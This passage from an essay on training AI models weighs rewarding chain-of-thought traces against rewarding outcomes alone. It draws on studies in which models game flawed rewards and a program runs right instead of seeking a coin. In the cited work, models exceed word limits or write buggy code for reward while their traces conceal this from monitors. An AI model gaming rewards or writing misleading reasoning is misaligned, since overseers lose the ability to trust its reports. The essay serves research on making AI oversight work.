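Developers' main advantage over schools is that they can repeat the work. A school can't teach the same girl twice, once with marks for her sketchbook and once without. Levy and colleagues could delete a sentence and see what the model wrote instead. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a sound reward and one with a flawed one, so they could attribute differences between the models to the reward. Developers can also record a model's activations and keep a copy of the model from before the training.

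All this weakens premise 3, because a developer doesn't have to judge a trace by reading it. But outsiders who see only the text are in much the same position as an examiner. And if a developer trains a model until it passes a test of faithfulness, the test becomes another mark. Keeping some tests out of training avoids this, but the developer needs discipline not to train on them when a model fails them and is otherwise ready to sell.

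Students may also learn from keeping a record, which gives schools a reason to require one even if it is poor evidence. Levy and colleagues mention research suggesting that people learn by explaining their thinking. This benefit is the best argument for marking students' records, but it lends little support to rewarding models' traces. If writing something down helps a model reach the right answer, an outcome reward already encourages it, as R1-Zero's lengthening traces showed.

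### Why not reward only outcomes?

The argument does not justify rewarding only results, because a result is a measure too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and its results were perfect until somebody moved the coin.

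This problem persists in better models. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's account of its experiments with a monitor, reports that as the company scaled up training by reward, its agents found more complex cheats that were harder to detect. Wang and Huang expect the gap between what developers want and what they score to widen as models use more tools, because any two tools can go wrong together. Going from five tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190, and few developers will increase their testing at that rate.

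Leaving the trace out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. Yan and Hewitt rewarded only outputs, but deliberately used rewards that conflicted with the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two responses that people considered equally good, and the reward favoured responses from Google's Gemini over those from Claude. In a programming task, the reward went to programs that passed only some of the tests.

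The models trained on flawed rewards learned to do what earned the reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on sound rewards. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of these cases, even though training had not penalised the models for admitting anything. On the word-limit task, the traces were mostly about staying within the limit, but the answers could run to three times the permitted length.

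These rewards were unusually perverse because they gave nothing for a correct program, whereas the faulty tests developers write by accident normally reward correct programs too. The habits were also simple enough to learn without planning, so the traces may have shown no plan because there was none. Still, the experiment shows that a flawed outcome reward can produce misleading traces by itself. A penalty on what a model writes in its answer can also affect its reasoning, as *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes.

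Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to change the training prompt rather than score the traces or rely on outcomes alone. They showed a language model a selection of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, had it guess what the reward favoured, and put the best guess into the prompt during training. The models still misbehaved, but a reader could now see this in the traces, which began to mention the real target, including, in the programming task, the need to write a buggy solution. Depending on the measure, monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points.

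The multitask model doesn't support rewarding outcomes alone either. Right answers are only the part of an AI model's work that is easiest to measure, and a strong reward for them can draw effort away from the rest, as test scores did for the teachers. Holmstrom and Milgrom would consider a weaker reward or a fixed wage. A worker on a fixed wage still does some work, but a model given the same reward for every attempt would learn nothing, because each $A_i$ would be zero. The nearest equivalent in training is to stop training on a task once the model is good enough at it, which few companies would want to do.

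Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative work. A developer can try something similar by scoring the final solution but not the trace, though this never separates the two completely.

A developer can also add measures that don't involve the trace. In the sorting example, a hidden fourth list or a reviewer who reads the program would expose the model that stores three answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's solution applies here because honest work does well on all these measures, while this cheat does well on only one. The developer can then keep the trace as a separate check.
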